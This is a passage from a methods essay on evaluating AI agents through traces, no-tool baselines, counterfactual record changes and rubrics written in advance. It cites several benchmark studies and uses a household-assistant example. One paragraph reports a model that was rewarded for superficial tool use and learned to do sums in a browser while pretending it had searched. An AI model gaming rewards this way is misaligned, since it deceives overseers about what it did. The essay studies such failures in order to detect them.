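Traces can reveal faults in the benchmark as well as in the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did and what it produced. They advise evaluators to

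1. decide what the analysis is meant to establish,
2. confirm that the logs contain everything needed for that purpose,
3. write rules for labelling the runs and check the labels against human judgement, and
4. compare the labels with the scores.

They applied this to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often than the less capable ones. Two language models then read the traces of failed runs and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. The researchers also checked every task by hand and found that half were flawed. In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

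Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the flawed tasks was about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). The evidence that these tasks were flawed comes from reading them, not from the rise. A large rise was likely because the search had started with tasks that agents failed. The flawed tasks also make the airline figures in the gating study less certain than the retail ones, because an unreliable answer key affects which runs count as successes.

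The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two completed a similar share of tasks consistently.

The language models found almost all of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged some that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine others, and GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 others. A separate manual review by Amazon researchers also differed from the list, flagging 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25.

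Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so they reject the objection that any route to the right answer counts as success. A lucky guess about the thermostat predicts very little, and an evaluator can tell from the trace that it was a guess.

### Several valid routes

A trace check can be unfair to an agent that gets the right facts in an unexpected way. The assistant might learn about the broken humidifier from `get_appliances`, from a resident's stored memories or from Tom himself. An evaluator who insists on `get_appliances` would wrongly fail runs that used either of the other two sources. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by first listing the necessary facts, then listing every call or message that could supply them.

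Checking the record of tool calls doesn't help if the evaluator has overlooked an acceptable outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* describes a case in which GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and then offered a new booking, which the airline's rules allow. The answer key required the database to stay the same, so the agent would have failed if it had made the booking. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation first.

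Some steps must happen in a fixed way. For example, a company may require the customer's confirmation before a refund, and a grader can reasonably fail any run without it. A request for an evening routine has few such steps, so the evaluator should usually check which facts the agent had and accept any sequence of tool calls.

### Calls made for show

An agent can call the right tool, receive the right result and still give the answer it would have given anyway. *ToolGate* (2026) tested for this in agents that answer multiple-choice questions about images, by making them commit to an answer just before and just after each tool call. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, it didn't change whether the answer was right, and most descriptions of the result say the answer itself didn't change either.

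A tool call can be useful even if it doesn't change the answer. If the assistant expects the purifier to work, checking before recommending it is still worthwhile, even though the advice stays the same. A call may also affect the answer only in combination with later calls.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* separated the effect of a tool call from that of its result by editing recorded runs of two image agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. DeepEyesV2's behavior stayed closer to normal with only the call left in than with only the result left in, so making the call seemed to matter more than what it returned. Thyme depended more on the result.

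An ordinary trace can't distinguish these two agents, because each agent's trace would show a call followed by a result. A trace can show that an agent had the evidence and that its answer agrees with that evidence. Showing that the answer depended on the evidence requires an experiment, such as changing a fact and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Missing and withheld traces

A missing record of a call doesn't prove that the agent never made the call. *AgenticFinBench* leaves the call counts blank, instead of entering zero, for two of its 18 configurations because they produced only partial traces. The same gaps could make a well-supported claim look unsupported. At Infineon, one connection to GPT-5.1 silently dropped the model's reasoning from the log while everything else appeared to work.

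Evaluators should record "unknown" as a separate finding when a log is incomplete. If the log of Tom's assistant stops after the second call, nobody can tell whether it checked the humidifier. Evaluators can test the logging by running a task with a known set of calls and confirming that all of them appear.

Developers may also withhold complete traces to protect private data or trade secrets, or to keep benchmark answers out of training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A household assistant's tool results would include Ines's medical details. Removing those details would protect her privacy, but evaluators could no longer check the advice about the candle. An evaluator with controlled access could check the full trace and publish only the findings.

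### Why more calls aren't always better

If tool calls count towards a score, developers have a reason to train agents to make more of them, including useless ones. OpenAI found a deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking that it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and it tests GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same behaviour. A forum user named Jayjader quoted a passage, attributed to OpenAI, that appears to describe this behaviour. According to the passage, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to do sums in the browser while acting as if it had searched. This evidence is second-hand, but it is a direct example of how rewarding tool calls can lead to useless ones.

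Having a tool available can do harm even when a model doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* tested this with 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. In each pair, one question needed a tool, such as a request for the current weather in Paris, and the other needed only general knowledge of the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the general-knowledge questions with and without the tool available. Nobody told them to use it or rewarded them for using it.

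| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool and added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

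Across all six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Needless calls explain only part of the drop. Llama called the tool on most questions, but Flash-Lite rarely did and still lost 76 percentage points. Flash-Lite correctly named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Grok called the tool twice as often as Flash-Lite and got every question right.

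The last column shows the effect of telling models that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer. This helped the four worst-affected models a lot, but it had mixed effects on the questions that did need a tool. On those questions, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4% and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%, while Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

These results concern the availability of tools, so they don't show what would happen if a benchmark rewarded calls. They do show that neither a high nor a low number of calls is a reliable sign of quality. A score based on the trace should give credit for claims that have the support they need, and the benchmark should include some requests that need no lookup, as Soni's control tasks do. For example, if Tom asks why people sleep better in a cool room, an assistant can answer well without reading the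 thermostat.

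## Tests that show whether a recommendation depends on the data

An evaluator can run Tom's assistant again without the data, or with one fact changed, to find out whether Ines's asthma affected the evening routine. The evaluator can also design the task and scoring rules so that a routine that would suit any home loses points.

### Removing the tools and the data

A no-tool baseline is the score of a model that gets the request but neither the tools nor the records behind them. The evaluator scores its answers in the usual way and reports the difference:

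margin = score with tools − score without tools or data.

With the invented figures from the earlier example, the margin is 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.63 for the thermostat question and 0.745 − 0.80 = −0.055 for the evening routine. The agent scored higher on the routine, but it could have earned that whole score without reading the data.

The evaluator has to remove the data as well as the tools. In the smart-home study's "No Tools" condition, the prompt still contained the whole household record. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar control, in which the model sees the scene but has to commit to one action without seeing the result. Such controls measure how much the model gains from interacting with an environment, but not how much it gains from the data.

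*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how well models answer questions meant for search agents when they can't search. Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions within four attempts, averaging 38.9%. Final scores alone don't show how much a model gained from searching. On one benchmark, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points from searching, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4 points.

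Margins also vary by domain, so a single margin for a whole benchmark can mislead. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), seeing the image raised accuracy on visual questions by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

The wording of the baseline prompt also affects the margin, because a model without records may reply that it can't tell, which lowers the baseline and makes the margin look larger. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions without their images to see whether it reasons differently under two prompts, one with no mention of the missing image and one with a notice that the image had been removed and a request for a best guess. Asking for a best guess is the fairer comparison for Tom's routine, because the evaluator wants to know how well the model can do with general knowledge alone.

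A margin may be small because the task does not need the data, the agent ignores it, or the scorer cannot tell the difference. *UXBench Pro* (2026) shows how much the scorer matters. Its evaluators compared answers written with and without a user's profile. They preferred the profile-free answer in 62.5% of comparisons when they could not see the profile, and in 54.8% when they could. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift, so most of it came from the match between the answer and the user. A scorer that cannot see the profile can therefore miss the value of useful personalisation, although even evaluators who saw it slightly preferred the profile-free answers.

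An evaluator can also give the agent someone else's data instead of none. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's records with similar records from another user, records from a random user, or another user's whole profile. If Tom's assistant scores just as well with the neighbours' records, it isn't using anything specific to his flat.

### Changing a fact and comparing the answers

In a counterfactual test, the evaluator changes a relevant fact in the record behind the tools without telling the agent, then checks whether the answer changes as it should. The counterfactual questions in *PersonalHomeBench*, by contrast, state the change.

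Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, applied this method to 224 cancer cases with treatment recommendations from expert oncologists. Before running any model, Turk wrote 12 kinds of change and a rule for what each should do to the advice. For example, if a program changes a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should drop the drugs that target HER2. An LLM judge compares the recommendations before and after the change and gives

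- 1 if they changed as the rule requires,
- 0.5 if the model changed them only in part, or acknowledged the new fact but kept its advice, and
- 0 if they did not change.

The average is the Causal Sensitivity Score. Turk also scored how well each model's original recommendations overlapped with the oncologists'. In the main test, the prompt included the patient's chart. In a further test, which covered only changes in surgery status, the models had to read the chart through a tool.

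| Model | Overlap with experts | Sensitivity, all changes | Surgery changes, chart in prompt | Surgery changes, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.170 | 0.230 |

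Grok 4.20 came last on overlap and first on sensitivity. Turk describes the two rankings as nearly opposite, but with only six models the pattern could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36). GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence that the two measures can diverge. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on overlap but had the lowest sensitivity of the six, and its sensitivity was still the lowest when Claude Opus 4.7 judged every model.

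The tool test used 100 combinations of case and change per model (99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score, but it was only 0.273. It fully updated its advice in 14% of combinations and earned half a point in another 26%. GPT-5.4 never fully updated its advice, but a check of its tool calls would have found nothing wrong, because it read much the same parts of the chart as the other models.

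These low scores may partly reflect faulty edits. Of the 49 surgery cases that medical annotators reviewed, 29 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one annotator, for instance because the program had added curative surgery to the chart of a patient whose cancer had spread. The program could also delete an operation from one part of the chart while leaving "post-op" in notes elsewhere. A model that sensibly kept its advice the same in such a case would score 0. Five of the six models did no better on the 20 coherent cases, but each model had only one to five of those cases. No independent clinician had vetted the rules.

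### Two changes to the household

Suppose the assistant recommends having the humidifier repaired and, because of Ines's asthma, avoiding scented products. The evaluator makes copies of the household's records and changes one fact in each copy.

| Change to the records | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| Ines no longer has asthma | The asthma warning disappears |
| The humidifier works | The repair advice disappears |
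| The kitchen oven has a new model number | The asthma warning and repair advice stay as they were |

On an open task, the rules can cover only advice that the facts require or rule out. The evaluator shouldn't require a scented candle once Ines is healthy, because a routine without one is still good. The evaluator also has to change every record that mentions the fact. If Ines's profile lists no asthma but a stored memory still mentions her inhaler, the assistant has good reason to keep the warning.

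The evaluator then calculates two rates:

- change rate = comparisons where the advice changed as required ÷ comparisons with a relevant change
- stay rate = comparisons where the advice stayed the same ÷ comparisons with an irrelevant change

Here are invented results for three agents. Each comparison with the new oven number checks either the asthma warning or the repair advice.

| Agent | Asthma removed | Humidifier fixed | Change rate | New oven number | Stay rate |
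|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the records | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 85% | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Gives every home the same routine | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Includes each piece of advice at random | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 20 of 40 | 50% |

The stay rate alone would rank the agent with the fixed routine highest, and the random agent would rank above that agent on the change rate alone, although neither uses the records. Both rates are needed to show that the first agent responds only to the facts that matter.

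*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested real models and found that agents keep an answer after an irrelevant addition more easily than they revise it after a premise changes. This supports measuring both, since a test with only irrelevant changes would make agents look too good.

Models can also change advice that should stay the same. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote descriptions of patients to change their gender or tone. In cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite, individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Both models are from older generations. The drop in accuracy understates how often the advice changed, because a wrong answer that becomes right offsets a right one that becomes wrong.

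### Separating a real change from random variation

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator should also repeat the test without changing anything. In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025), lists of recommended apps from repeated identical requests had an average similarity of 0.678, where 1 means identical. Asking the models to consider security and privacy produced lists with a similarity of 0.454 to the originals, a change well beyond random variation. Asking them to consider the user interface made little difference, with a similarity of 0.642.

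*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) tests choices between two options in four stages. The first repeats the request, the second rewords it or reorders the options, the third adds plausible details, and the fourth moves to related situations. A recommendation that holds through all four stages gets the highest rating, "strong warrant". This rating measures how widely a recommendation holds. An agent that ignored every detail and always chose the same option would also get it, so the rating alone can't show that a recommendation depends on the data.

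### Planting facts and false premises

An evaluator can also test an agent on a single home in which the obvious answer is wrong. The broken humidifier is a planted fact if the evaluator put it in the records to catch agents that don't check them. The request itself can also contain a false premise, as when Tom asks for a routine that uses the humidifier. A sound answer then has to point out that the humidifier is broken.

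*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data doesn't include type sizes. A model that misses the problem may recommend a book and invent the size. On average, the models detected 51.5% of the flaws. The two Llama models detected about 20%, and the other nine averaged 58%.

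The rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The household requests below are invented to match the study's categories.

| Problem with the request | Household example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| It needs information that the data doesn't contain | "Use the quietest appliance", with no noise levels on record | 76.8% |
| It goes beyond what the assistant can or should do | "Order a new humidifier", to an assistant that can't buy anything | 67.2% |
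| It contradicts itself or the data | "Run the humidifier", when it is broken | 62.9% |
| It leaves out a necessary detail | "Set the heating for our guest", without naming the room | 10.0% |

Requests with missing details make up 28% of the total. Without them, the average detection rate would be about 68%. Failures on these requests are also the most debatable, because an assistant that recommends one of several suitable items may be doing what the user wants.

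A model that objected to every request would detect every flaw, so the benchmark also needs clean requests. On 400 pairs of clean and corrupted requests, the 11 models detected 49.45% of the flaws and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the clean requests.

A model may notice a flaw even if its final answer doesn't mention it. Chen and colleagues had access to the reasoning of seven models. In 26.9% of the cases where the reasoning identified a flaw, the final answer didn't mention it. For requests with missing details, that figure was 73%.

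These models had all the data in the prompt, so the study doesn't test whether an agent would look anything up. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested that with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each has a simple request and a hidden complication that the agent can discover. In one, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. The lecture is playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings, so turning on captions on the phone doesn't help. The agent could discover this by calling `get_playback_route`. It passes only if the right device ends up in the right state, regardless of what it tells the user.

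In 73% of the scenarios involving AirPlay, Apple's system for sending media to other devices, agents failed to check where the media was playing. Eight models showed this failure. The figure comes from an analysis of partly failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents skip lookups in general. The researchers had also revised the scenarios to make models fail, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. That selection also affects the best overall pass rate, 48.3% for GPT-5.2-pro.

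The material around a planted fact affects how easily an agent finds it. *WorkWorlds* (2026) ran the same eight tasks twice, once in a simulated company built before anyone chose the tasks and once with materials that experts had selected for those tasks. With the selected materials, agents were more likely to find the evidence, and they passed 76.7% of the time instead of 68.0%. Likewise, a fault is easier to find in a list of three appliances than in a full year of household records.

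Planted facts reveal only the failures that the evaluator thought of. An agent that checks the humidifier may still overlook a medicine that makes Ines drowsy.

### Writing the rubric before the answer

An evaluator who writes the scoring rules after reading a fluent answer may adapt them to that answer. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the rules for each reply before the tested model writes it. A language model called the Planner writes the conditions for a pass, partial credit and a fail, which the tested model never sees. The Planner uses only details that the user has already mentioned.

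In one conversation, the user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading a hatchback after work the next day. A useful reply suggests packing the projector stand and extension cord last, so that they come out first, while wishing the user a safe drive adds nothing useful. Generic offers of help always fail. GPT-5.5 did best of 16 models at replying after the user's task is complete, but only 37.2% of its replies passed. Fourteen models had pass rates below 20%.

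To check the LLM judge, Harfi and colleagues asked people to score replies with the same rubrics. On the 45 replies with at least three human ratings, the judge gave the same grade as the majority 29 times and was within one grade 42 times. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 (1 is perfect). The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.69 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The judge is therefore more useful for comparing models over many replies than for deciding a single case.

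The size of GPT-5.5's lead also depended on the judge. On replies after the task was complete, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points when the judge was GPT-5.4, which was also the Planner. The lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

For Ines and Tom's flat, a rubric might read:

- Pass: the routine avoids scents, doesn't rely on the humidifier, and includes a step chosen because of Ines's asthma.
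- Partial credit: it avoids scents and the humidifier but would suit any home.
- Fail: it recommends a scented product or the broken humidifier.

The answer must include a step that addresses the asthma because a generic routine could happen to be free of scents. Mentioning the asthma isn't enough either. The rubric in *LUNAR* (2026) gives at most 3 points to an answer that only repeats a user's data, and reserves 4 and 5 for answers that reason from it. The judge must also imagine another person's data in place of the user's, and can give at most 3 points if the advice would still hold. This check takes less work than a counterfactual test because it doesn't need a second run, but it relies on the judge's guess.

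A rubric written before the answers can still be incomplete. Unsupported answers could score well on Qin and colleagues' rubrics, which were also written first, until the rubrics specified what the evidence allowed. Strict rules can also reject a good routine that the evaluator didn't foresee.

### A scorecard for two agents

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 closed and 100 open tasks. The evaluator scores the closed answers against a key and the open ones with an LLM judge that can't see the household's records. Agent A succeeds on 85% of all tasks and Agent B on 81%, so A appears better.

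The evaluator then runs the other tests and asks people with access to the records to review the answers that passed. An unnoticed failure is an accepted answer that turns out to be unsupported or to conflict with the records. The reviewers rate the harm of each one using Rabanser and colleagues' weights, from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high).

| Measure | A, closed | B, closed | A, open | B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
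| Success | 82% | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| No-tool baseline | 6% | 6% | 85% | 60% |
| Margin (percentage points) | 76 | 72 | 3 | 24 |
| Tasks where the agent skipped a needed call | 8% | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| Change rate | 84% | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| Stay rate | 96% | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Unnoticed failures | 2 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Average severity of those failures | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Success after review | 80% | 76% | 48% | 76% |

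Agent A is slightly better than Agent B on closed tasks. On open tasks, A earns almost all of its score from general knowledge, usually skips the lookup, and rarely changes its recommendation when a fact changes. A's 40 unnoticed failures have a total severity of 18, while B's eight have a total severity of 3. Averaged over both kinds of task, success after review is 64% for A and 76% for B, which reverses their original order.

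That average reverses the order only because the benchmark has as many open tasks as closed ones. If 90% of the tasks were closed, success after review would be

- 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 48 = 76.8% for A, and
- 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 76 = 76.0% for B.

Agent A would be ahead again, and the average would not show that A scores 28 points lower than B on open tasks. Someone who wants an assistant to read out settings might reasonably choose A, but someone who wants advice about the home would do better with B. They can see this only if the evaluator reports the two kinds of task separately.

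### What the measures cost

The table shows the minimum work for each measure.

| Measure | Runs per task | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | Write an answer key or rubric |
| Margin | 1 | Almost none |
| Needed calls skipped | None | List the facts each task needs and the calls that supply them |
| Response to changed facts | 3 | Write a rule for each change and check that the edited records make sense |
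| Severity of unnoticed failures | None | Review accepted answers against the records and rate the harm |

Testing changed facts takes three runs, one with a relevant change, one with an irrelevant change and one with no change. At five runs per task, the 200 tasks in the scorecard would take 1,000 runs per agent, compared with 200 for a success score alone. A run with tools can also involve many model calls. Turk's tool test, which covered only surgery changes, took 900 runs and about 7,600 model calls, plus 600 calls to the judge.

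Expert time may be the larger expense. Gourabathina and colleagues collected 7,356 physician annotations to get about three opinions on each of 2,454 patient descriptions. Evaluators can reduce the work by having experts review a random sample of accepted answers, plus every accepted answer whose trace lacks a needed call. They should report the two groups separately, because the group with missing calls will probably contain more failures.

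The no-tool baseline is the best first test on a small budget because it needs no new records or rules. If the agent scores much higher on open tasks with tools than without them, its score depends on the data to some extent. If the two scores are nearly the same, the evaluator can run counterfactual tests on a few dozen of those tasks to see whether the agent is ignoring the records or the scoring doesn't reward using them.
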